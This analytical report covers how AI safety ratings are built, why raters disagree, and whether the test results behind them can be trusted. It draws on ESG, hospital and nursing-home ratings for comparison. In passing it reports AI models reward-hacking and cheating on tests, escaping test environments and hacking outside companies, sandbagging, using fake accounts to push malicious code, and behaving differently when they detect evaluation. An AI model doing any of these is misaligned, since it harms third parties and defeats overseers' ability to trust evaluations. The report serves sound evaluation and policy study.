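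SaferAI is the clearest example outside the United States of an organization that rates AI companies. In China, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory publish a recurring assessment of the risks from frontier models. The latest version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February. It is a technical report for specialists, more like a long evaluation than a ranking for buyers.

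The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses countries instead of companies. It uses public information to assess 24 countries' preparedness to govern frontier AI on 22 indicators, and cautions against treating the results as a ranking. The report, whose contributors include staff of the large Chinese technology companies Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, calls for safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence others can review.

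In September 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a report that drew together what AI companies had submitted under a voluntary G7 reporting framework. The Future of Life Institute describes it as one of the first comparative views of companies' risk management. The report comes closer to the kind of comparison that a common format might allow, and it suggests that answers to a shared set of questions can be compared. But companies chose whether to take part, and the OECD was an established public body, so this isn't a case of a mandate attracting a new rater.

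The field is smaller than it looks because several of the raters share evidence and people. The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, takes some benchmark results from the Center for AI Safety, and builds on research tracking from the website AI Lab Watch. Yi Zeng, who sits on the institute's panel, also co-led the World Internet Conference report, to which two people from SaferAI contributed. SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic first, but they partly relied on the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for that ranking than it would be if they had worked independently.

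| Rater | Main evidence | What it does with the evidence | What it publishes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Companies' frameworks | Scores 65 criteria | Percentages, with quotations and reasons | SaferAI, a nonprofit |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, a survey and others' test results | Averages grades from seven experts | Grades and the evidence given to the panel | The institute, a nonprofit |
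| Guidelight | Public documents | Grades readiness for a loss of control | Grades for five companies | Unclear |
| Gray Swan | Its own tests | Compares models on 17 tests | Results for each model | Gray Swan, by its own account |
| Artificial Analysis | Its own tests | Combines capability results into an index | Scores and rankings | Unclear |

Readers need to know who funds a rater even if it is a nonprofit, because donors can have interests too. A rater that grades companies on transparency should make its own funding easy to find.

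### What SB 53 has contributed so far

Among these raters, there is no documented case of a rating, product or tracker created because of the reports published under SB 53 since January 2026. Somebody may have built a small one without attracting attention, and the law is less than a year old. But the established raters offer a few clues about why the law has made so little visible difference.

The Future of Life Institute had already published at least two editions of its AI safety index before the law took effect. In the *AI Safety Index* (2025), released that July, it noted that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed rules for frontier AI. For the 2026 edition, it gave its expert panel an outline of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as background, and told them that the outline was not a scoring guide.

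The panel probably had some documents that companies had published to comply with California's law. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is the best evidence that disclosure laws have supplied material for a rating, but it is based on timing, and the same companies had published frameworks or system cards before they had to. The institute also complains that the new frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

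In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave its top grades to Anthropic (2.67), OpenAI (2.31) and Google DeepMind (2.08). Seven months later, all three scores were within 0.07 points of those grades. The institute had added two indicators and a new panel member in the meantime, so comparing the scores can't isolate the effect of SB 53. The small change does suggest that disclosures under the law revealed little that changed the experts' minds.

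Two smaller projects also stayed inactive even though information had become easier to get. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch and a second site, AI Safety Claims, which examined companies' claims about their models. When the institute published its 2026 index, neither site had been updated since September 2025. The edition of METR's comparison that discusses SB 53 came out in December 2025, too early to use any reports required by the law.

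Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy chief who led the auditing proposal discussed earlier, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that it promotes outside audits and is working on standards for them. Although the timing fits, AVERI doesn't rate companies, and it would be odd to count it as a product of a law that requires publication but no audit.

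The hospital pricing mandate released price data that outsiders had never seen and that insurers would pay for. SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires summaries of the kind that the largest AI developers already published. In terms of the entry condition set out earlier, it barely lowered the cost of gathering data and didn't change the cost of checking them, nor did it supply a customer.

### Whether raters need a mandate

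A sceptic of disclosure laws could point out that AI already has raters, and that several work without developers' help. Gray Swan's results are in one respect better than anything SB 53 produces, because every model took the same tests. A mandate that gave raters more summaries of different tests would be a poor substitute. On this view, governments should leave raters alone or pay for more testing.

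Supporters of a mandate can point out that the same raters have little information to work with. The Future of Life Institute got answers from barely half the companies it asked, and its reliance on goodwill is becoming riskier. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, and that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Companies can likewise stop answering surveys, as xAI did.

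In an August *Fortune* commentary, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make the complaint more strongly, arguing that outsiders have no independent way to distinguish companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. They say the public sees only what companies choose to disclose, and can't tell whether they assess risks consistently. Freedman runs Fathom, which backs the FRONTIER Act, and the commentary promotes the bill. The claim is slightly overstated, since outside testers can compare how public models behave. But test results don't show whether a developer monitors its internal systems properly or would delay a profitable release.

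Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 support this part of their argument. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so neither disclosure could affect the grades it published that summer, in which Anthropic came first.

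Neither a survey nor a duty to publish would have revealed the break-ins in Anthropic's case, because the company didn't know about them. An outsider with access to the logs might have found them. Outside tests of the finished model probably would not have, since the failure came partly from how people had set up the test environment.

Freedman and Hadfield want licensed independent verification organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They expect the FRONTIER Act to create a market for this work. They argue that groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already have much of the expertise, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. In the other sectors, income seems to have mattered more than format in attracting intermediaries, so a verification mandate, which gives verifiers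 paying customers, is more likely to bring in new organisations than a publication mandate, which gives raters data. These organisations would be hired to check companies, though, and the public would get a comparison only if their findings were published and somebody put them side by side.

The case for mandatory disclosure is strongest for facts that only a developer has, such as the risks from models it uses internally and the results of tests run without safeguards. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish either. That no one has built a rater on SB 53 reports is therefore weak evidence about what a law requiring this information would achieve.

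## How results become a rating, and why raters disagree

To turn results into a grade, a rater has to decide what counts as safety, how to measure it, how to put different measures on one scale, and how much weight each deserves. It then has to set the boundaries between grades and work out which differences could be due to chance. Careful raters can make these decisions differently and so rank the same developers in different orders.

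### What to count and how to measure it

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis added a safety index to its capability rankings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context matters a lot. This is a sensible start, but a hospital couldn't learn from the index whether a model protects patients' records.

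Raters who agree on what to count can still get very different numbers. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted clues to hidden answers in difficult tasks and recorded how often models went after the answers. They first ran each model in its developer's own harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task, then reran six of the models in a general-purpose harness. Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, which took it from the most honest of the six to the least. Both figures are correct, but a rater who reported one without naming the harness would mislead anyone using the model in the other harness.

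Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without any separate safety filters, because a determined attacker could do the same. This suits a rating of misuse risk, but a company that adds its own filters to an open-weight model may get safer behaviour than the index suggests.

### Putting measures on one scale

If lower is better on a measure, a rater can subtract each result from 100, so models that fail 1%, 2% and 3% of the time score 99, 98 and 97. The rater can instead stretch the scale between the best and worst models, which gives the same three models 100, 50 and 0. Stretching makes small differences look large, and a model's score can change when the rater adds another model. The Future of Life Institute avoids the second problem by asking its reviewers to grade against absolute standards.

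Measures with equal weights can still have unequal influence. CheatBench's overall score is the plain average of ten categories. Nine are percentages of tasks or attempts that involved cheating. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinions or interests. Sycophancy scores run only from 9 to 35, so this category can separate two models by at most 2.6 points in the overall score, compared with 10 points for the drawing competition category, where scores run from 0 to 100.

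### Choosing the weights

Suppose model A scores 95, 60 and 80 on three safety measures, and model B scores 80, 85 and 75. Higher is better on all three.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 78.3 | 80.0 | B |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 85.0 | 80.0 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 75.6 | 79.8 | B |
| Worst score only | 60 | 75 | B |

With equal weights, A's score is (95 + 60 + 80) / 3 = 78.3. With the second set of weights, it is 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 85. If the second and third measures share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever the first measure has more than 40% of the total. A rater could publish that threshold beside the ranking, so readers who disagree with the weights can see whether their own would change the result.

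Real results can be just as sensitive to weighting. *FORTRESS* (2025) tested models on dangerous requests and on harmless versions of the same requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14.09 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while OpenAI's o1 had 21.69 and 5.2. Subtracting each figure from 100 and averaging the two results puts o1 ahead, 86.6 to 82.1. Claude leads only if the risk score gets more than about 69% of the weight. Both models are long out of date, but current raters still have to choose how to weight the two scores. Artificial Analysis includes a version of FORTRESS in its index and gives refusing harmful requests more weight than answering harmless ones because of the kind of harms the benchmark covers.

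CheatBench's overall cheating rates for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are 46% and 47%. Fable would lead by 41% to 53% if the drawing competition were left out, but Astra would lead by 42% to 46% if the tedious calculations category were left out instead. The one-point gap in the published ranking is therefore very weak evidence of which model is more honest.

### When the worst score should decide

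In an average, a high score in one area offsets a low score in another. This is reasonable if customers would accept the trade, as many would accept slightly more refusals for slightly fewer factual errors. It makes less sense for catastrophic risk, because an attacker can choose the model's weakest point. If model A's 60 were for resisting requests for help with biological weapons and its 95 were for resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, the 95 wouldn't make a biological attack less likely.

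But a worst-score rule throws away a lot of information. If a rater applied it to CheatBench, seven of the nine models would tie, because each cheated every time in at least one category. The rule magnifies the effect of chance, since one unlucky result can decide the grade and each added test gives a model another chance of getting one. It also treats a 60 on a minor harm as worse than a 75 on a catastrophic one.

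The harmonic mean is a compromise that pulls the result towards the weakest score without ignoring the others. It is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. HiveTrace uses it in a leaderboard of filters, so that a good record of letting safe content through doesn't mask a failure to catch harmful content. For frontier models, it may be better to set a minimum score for each catastrophic risk, fail any model that misses one, and average only the less serious measures.

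### Where one grade ends

The Future of Life Institute converts scores to letters on the American grade-point scale, where a B− is 2.7 and a C+ is 2.3. It appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B− and raised five of the other eight companies' grades. The headline that no company did better than a C+ was partly a result of rounding down.

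Grade boundaries can also make a small change look significant. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but it kept its C. Readers who look only at the letters would think that only OpenAI's score had fallen.

### How much of a gap is chance

Whether the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test is secure depends on the number of runs. The table gives 95% intervals, the ranges that would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. They come from Wilson's formula, which handles rare failures better than the simplest textbook method:

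(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the assumed number of runs and z is 1.96.

| Runs per model | Interval for 0.8% | Interval for 4.1% | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.1% to 4.4% | 1.8% to 9.2% | Yes |
| 250 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 2.3% to 7.3% | Slightly |
| 500 | 0.3% to 2.0% | 2.7% to 6.2% | No |
| 1,000 | 0.4% to 1.6% | 3.0% to 5.5% | No |

With 125 runs, a 0.8% failure rate is a single failure, and Fable could easily be the more honest model. With 250, the intervals overlap slightly, but requiring no overlap is a strict standard, and a direct test of the difference would narrowly favour Astra. With 500, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

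Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. That implies at least 125 runs per model. The true number is probably higher, because no whole number of failures out of 125 gives a rate of 4.1%.

The intervals also assume that the runs are independent, but a model that cheats once in a scenario may well cheat there again. If m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, n runs give only as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at an assumed 0.5, 125 runs across 25 scenarios are equivalent to about 42 independent runs, 500 are equivalent to about 48, and no number of runs would be equivalent to more than 50. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would remove some of this noise, since both faced the same tasks. Several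 hundred runs could therefore be enough to show which model cheats less in these 25 scenarios, but a claim about cheating in general needs more scenarios. Both models clearly cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That count gives an interval of 11.3% to 17.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 12.6% falls inside the interval, so the results don't settle which of the two cheats more. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of 7.8% is well below it. If Mythos had a similar number of runs, a rater could safely place it ahead of GPT-5.4.

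Grades from a panel of experts have a different kind of uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute averages reviewers' grades within each of six areas and then averages the areas, but it keeps individual grades confidential. If five reviewers graded an area and one of them lowered a company's grade from a D to a D−, the company's overall score would fall by 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Without the individual grades, readers can't tell whether the panel broadly agreed or a few strong opinions decided a company's place.

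### Disagreement among older raters

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance for decades, and the raters still disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

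"Aggregate Confusion" (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) divides the disagreement among environmental, social and governance (ESG) raters into three sources. Scope is what a rater includes, such as whether a company's lobbying counts. Measurement is how raters judge an item they both include. For example, one might assess a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Weight is how much each item contributes to the total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

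Models A and B changed places only because the two raters weighted identical scores differently. ESG raters seldom start from identical scores, and if AI raters resemble them, a common set of weights would do little to reduce disagreement while raters still used different tests. Berg and his co-authors also found a "rater effect", in which a rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. An AI panel could have the same problem if one expert grades a company in several areas and a good impression of its research influences the expert's view of its governance.

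More disclosure doesn't necessarily make raters agree. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. They also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. One plausible reason is that raters have no shared rules for interpreting the additional information. The finding is an association, and companies that disclose a lot may also be harder to judge. Still, legislators shouldn't expect longer transparency reports to make AI ratings converge. Reports with standard fields are more likely to do so, because they address measurement, the largest source of disagreement in ESG ratings.

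Hospital raters had much better data and still disagreed. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four American ratings from U.S. News & World Report, HealthGrades, Leapfrog and Consumer Reports. No hospital was in the top group of all four. Of the 844 hospitals in at least one rater's top group, only 10% were also in another's. Twenty-seven hospitals were among the best according to one rater and among the worst according to another.

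Much of this disagreement came from differences in purpose. U.S. News looked for the hospitals best at treating unusually difficult cases, while Leapfrog looked for hospitals that protected patients from preventable harm. A hospital could be excellent at rare operations and careless about infections. However, Leapfrog and Consumer Reports both set out to rate safety but defined it differently, which is harder for a patient to understand.

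### Where AI raters part ways

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only | C | C− |
| SaferAI, safety frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |

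The raters disagree mostly because they assess different things. SaferAI grades only the written framework, while the other two also consider areas such as safety research. The institute's ratings of the companies' frameworks differ by only one step. Google's large overall lead comes from the other five areas, including its testing and the information it shares.

The institute and SaferAI still disagree slightly about the frameworks themselves, although the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. One reason may be that Google and Meta both published fuller frameworks after SaferAI's assessment. Another is that the ratings depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues marked Google down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" and credited Meta for setting out how particular threats could unfold, but the institute's reviewers could weigh those qualities differently.

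Weights matter here too, because Meta leads Google by only one point in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI gives a quarter of the total to each of four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Meta leads in three, but Google leads by 27% to 20% in treatment, which covers safeguards and security. If treatment counted for 35% and the other areas shared the rest equally, Google would win by 21.4% to 21.1%, so Meta's lead means little.

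CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker both measure cheating, but they rank models differently. In both, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok cheats more than Gemini on CheatBench (78% to 75%), but less on Gray Swan's tracker (50.9% to 62.8%).

The two tests tempt agents to cheat in different ways. CheatBench uses hard tasks, leaves the ban on cheating largely implicit, and counts failed attempts to cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes its test as measuring how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. A buyer can be fairly confident that Opus cheats less than the other two models, but not about which of those two cheats more.

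OpenAI's models are harder to compare. CheatBench gives GPT-6 Astra a rate of 47%. A press release from Gray Swan (2026) lists "GPT6-Astra" among the models with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%, but without an exact version number, this may be shorthand for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If it means the same model, the rates from the two tests differ sharply.

### Error or a difference of purpose

Some disagreement is useful because people use ratings for different purposes. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta well above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but on "current harms", which includes benchmark results and safety incidents, it gives both Chinese companies a C− and Meta a D−. A hospital choosing a chatbot might care most about current harms, while a legislator worried about future systems would want the full index, so a single agreed ranking would serve at least one of them badly.

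GPT-6 Sol has an overall cheating rate of 72% on CheatBench but never cheated in the software engineering category. Muse Spark 1.3 has a much lower overall rate, 39%, but cheated in half of the software tasks. A software company would have good reason to rank GPT-6 Sol above Muse Spark 1.3.

Companies can also use purpose as an excuse for a poor rating. Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, responded that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This is a fair objection to some indicators, because Mistral releases open-weight models. One indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have the weights. But the institute also criticised Mistral for not publishing a full safety framework, and a company that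 releases open models can still write one.

Two ratings can disagree and both be right if they measure different things, such as written commitments and behaviour. But if both are presented as ranking models by how often they cheat in ordinary office work, and the rankings are opposite, at least one has a flawed test, too few runs or a misleading label. When raters call their product simply a "safety score", readers can't tell which case applies, because the raters haven't said what the score measures.

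### What a rater must publish

Other people can reproduce a grade only if the rater publishes each decision behind it:

- the question the rating answers, whom it is for, and what it leaves out
- each measure, with the exact model version, harness and safeguards
- the score on each measure before any conversion, and the formula for converting it
- the weights, and how the rater treats missing results
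- the grade boundaries and the rounding rule
- the number of scenarios and runs, or each reviewer's grade, with names removed if necessary
- any changes since the last edition, and the rater's ties to the companies it rates

SaferAI comes close to this standard. Stelling and colleagues publish their weights as well as their reasoning, so a reader can change one judgement and recalculate the total. They score each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and admit that reasonable people could disagree about whether a practice is "partially" or "moderately" addressed. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

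The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence in full, so another panel could grade the same companies. But nobody can reproduce the institute's grades, because its reviewers choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential. Averaging Anthropic's six published letter grades gives 2.55 instead of the published 2.66, presumably because the institute averages the scores before rounding them. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the individual grades without reviewers' names and keep that benefit.

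Raters who run tests have a harder choice because of the risk of contamination. Gray Swan keeps its test items private but publishes its methods and each model's results, so others can check its arithmetic but can't repeat its tests. NIST suggests that evaluators in this position share a representative sample of tasks, the settings they used, and how they checked transcripts for cheating. It cites SWE-bench, a coding benchmark whose public logs let outsiders later assess how much a loophole had affected the leaderboard.

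Publishing the weights also has a drawback, because a developer can see which improvement would raise its grade with the least effort. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* nevertheless gives the weights for its capability index, 25% for each of four categories, along with a version number. Safety raters should do the same, because developers will probably work out roughly how a secret formula works after a few editions, while customers, who have less time and data, will not.

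## Whether the underlying results can be trusted

A rater can publish every weight and rounding rule and still give a wrong grade, because no formula can correct a bad test result. The test may measure something other than its name suggests, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. The developer may have published only its best result, or trained the model to do well on the test. The model may also have detected that it was being tested. Standardised disclosure helps with some of these faults and makes others worse.

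### Tests that measure something else

OpenAI takes its Challenging Prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared several GPT-5 models' scores on these prompts with the models' behaviour in ChatGPT after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the scores correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. The prompts may still be good for finding weaknesses, but a rater who presented the scores as a ranking of everyday safety would be mislabelling them.

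Agreement between two tests doesn't show what they measure either. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) collected answers from 15 models to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public set of chats from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates scenarios to draw out deception, sabotage of oversight and other serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, although most WildChat conversations are short and some consist only of a greeting. Ordinary chats may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or Petri's total score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as invented facts. The researchers don't know which, so a rater shouldn't present Petri's total as a measure of deception.

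Capability scores can be too high for a similar reason. In the hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described earlier, models cheated by searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the exercise, according to The Decoder. AISI warned that such cheating can make a test overstate a model's ability. It treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its detection software may have missed some cases.

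A common reporting format does little to fix this fault, and may make it worse by making a badly named score look more authoritative. Item-level data help more, as the bAbI questions about wolves and sheep showed. A rule could also require developers to state what each score implies about real use and to give their evidence.

### How hard the testers tried

A test for a dangerous ability shows only what the testers got the model to do. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 5% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer that allows one attempt can truthfully report 5%, but that figure understates the risk from a criminal who can try ten times.

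Developers have less reason to push for a high score on a weapons test, where it could delay the release, than on a coding benchmark, where it helps sell the model. Outside testers don't share that motive, but they often lack time. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. SecureBio narrowed its assessment. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A low score after four days of testing is weaker evidence that a model is safe than the same score after 20.

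A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which specialists call sandbagging. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report describes sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests as possible, with or without human instruction.

Disclosure helps if it covers the testers' hours, attempts, tools and extra training. Reed and colleagues examined three company reports, and none described these in full. But a regulator who prescribed a single attempt without tools would give developers an excuse to stop there. A better rule would set a minimum effort and let testers exceed it.

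### Choosing which result to publish

The clearest evidence on selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their matchups.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025.

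Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a developer submits ten copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1,215. With 27 copies, it will be about 1,220.

Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI developer. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

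LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimates the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the gain to shrink to zero as new votes arrive. It points out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. It also says that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy published in March 2024. It argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

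LMArena is probably right that the gain is smaller than the researchers' simulation suggests. Their paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. But the overlapping margins don't remove the problem, because a developer can still pick whichever of two equal models happened to score higher and gain four places. On Chatbot Arena, votes cast after release gradually correct the error. A safety score in a system card usually gets no such correction, because the developer publishes it once and nobody adds new data.

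Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The researchers wanted the site to publish every score, with no right to withdraw one. LMArena offered only that, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

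Standardised disclosure can do more about selective reporting than about any of the other faults. A rule could require developers to register their tests in advance and then publish every result, including those from versions they abandoned. If the rule standardises only the results that developers choose to publish, readers will not be able to tell a lucky score from a reliable one.

### Training towards a known test

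Singh and colleagues also trained models on a fixed amount of data while varying how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on Chatbot Arena itself, where people keep asking new questions. The objection is fair, but using a fixed set makes the experiment more relevant to disclosure laws, because a test standardized by law would probably be fixed too.

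Training a model towards a safety test can be useful if the improvement extends beyond the test. For example, a model that learns to refuse a test's chemical-weapons questions may also refuse similar questions from a real attacker. It becomes a problem when the model improves only on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments with planted temptations. Its average cheating rate across all of them was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable did cheat on an ordinary coding task with an accidental flaw. The work took a couple of days and can't show whether training caused the difference, but a rater who saw only the planted temptations would have overestimated Fable's honesty.

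Standardised disclosure probably makes this problem worse. If every customer compares the same published number, developers gain more by improving that number, even if nothing else improves.

### Models that notice the test

AISI (2026) reported in October that newer Claude models behaved better in its tests than Claude Mythos 5 had, and more often said they were being tested. Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A rater who gave the newer models a higher grade would be favouring Anthropic's explanation without conclusive evidence.

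A realistic test can quickly stop being realistic. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reported that none of the models tested could reliably tell simulated scenarios from real use. When AISI evaluated models including the newer Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, all of them could do so when asked. OpenAI has found that reasoning about whether a scenario is real increased as it trained o3 and later models to be more capable, so developers may produce this awareness unintentionally.

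The resulting error can go in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

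The results depended more on what the models thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. Models that correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them they were being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models are a small sample. Still, a rater clearly can't correct for awareness of testing by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

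In an experiment by peralice, adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two may be compatible because the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

Developers disclose more about how often models notice they are being tested than about how this changes the models' behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The blogger criticises Anthropic for giving neither the direction nor the size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A disclosure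 standard could require both, for instance by having developers run each behaviour test with and without a hint about its purpose. But a standard test becomes easier for models to recognise as more documents about it enter their training data.

### What happened with nursing home stars

American nursing homes show what can happen when a rating depends on the rated party's own data. In December 2008 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began giving every home one to five stars. The rating combined state inspection results with two sets of data that the homes reported themselves, one on residents' health and one on staffing during a two-week period around the annual inspection.

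CMS made the scoring stricter in February 2015, and nearly a third of nursing homes lost a star, but the change didn't make the underlying data more accurate. In April 2018 CMS replaced the homes' own staffing figures with daily payroll records. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News found that about seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12% across all homes. The records also showed low weekend staffing, which a two-week average had hidden.

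The health data took longer to fix. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) compared nursing homes' reports with hospital bills and found that homes had reported only 57.5% of the falls that caused residents major injuries. One rating measure counted residents on antipsychotic drugs but excluded those with schizophrenia, so a home could improve its score by recording a false diagnosis. In 2023 CMS began auditing these diagnoses and cutting the health-data rating to one star for homes that failed the audit.

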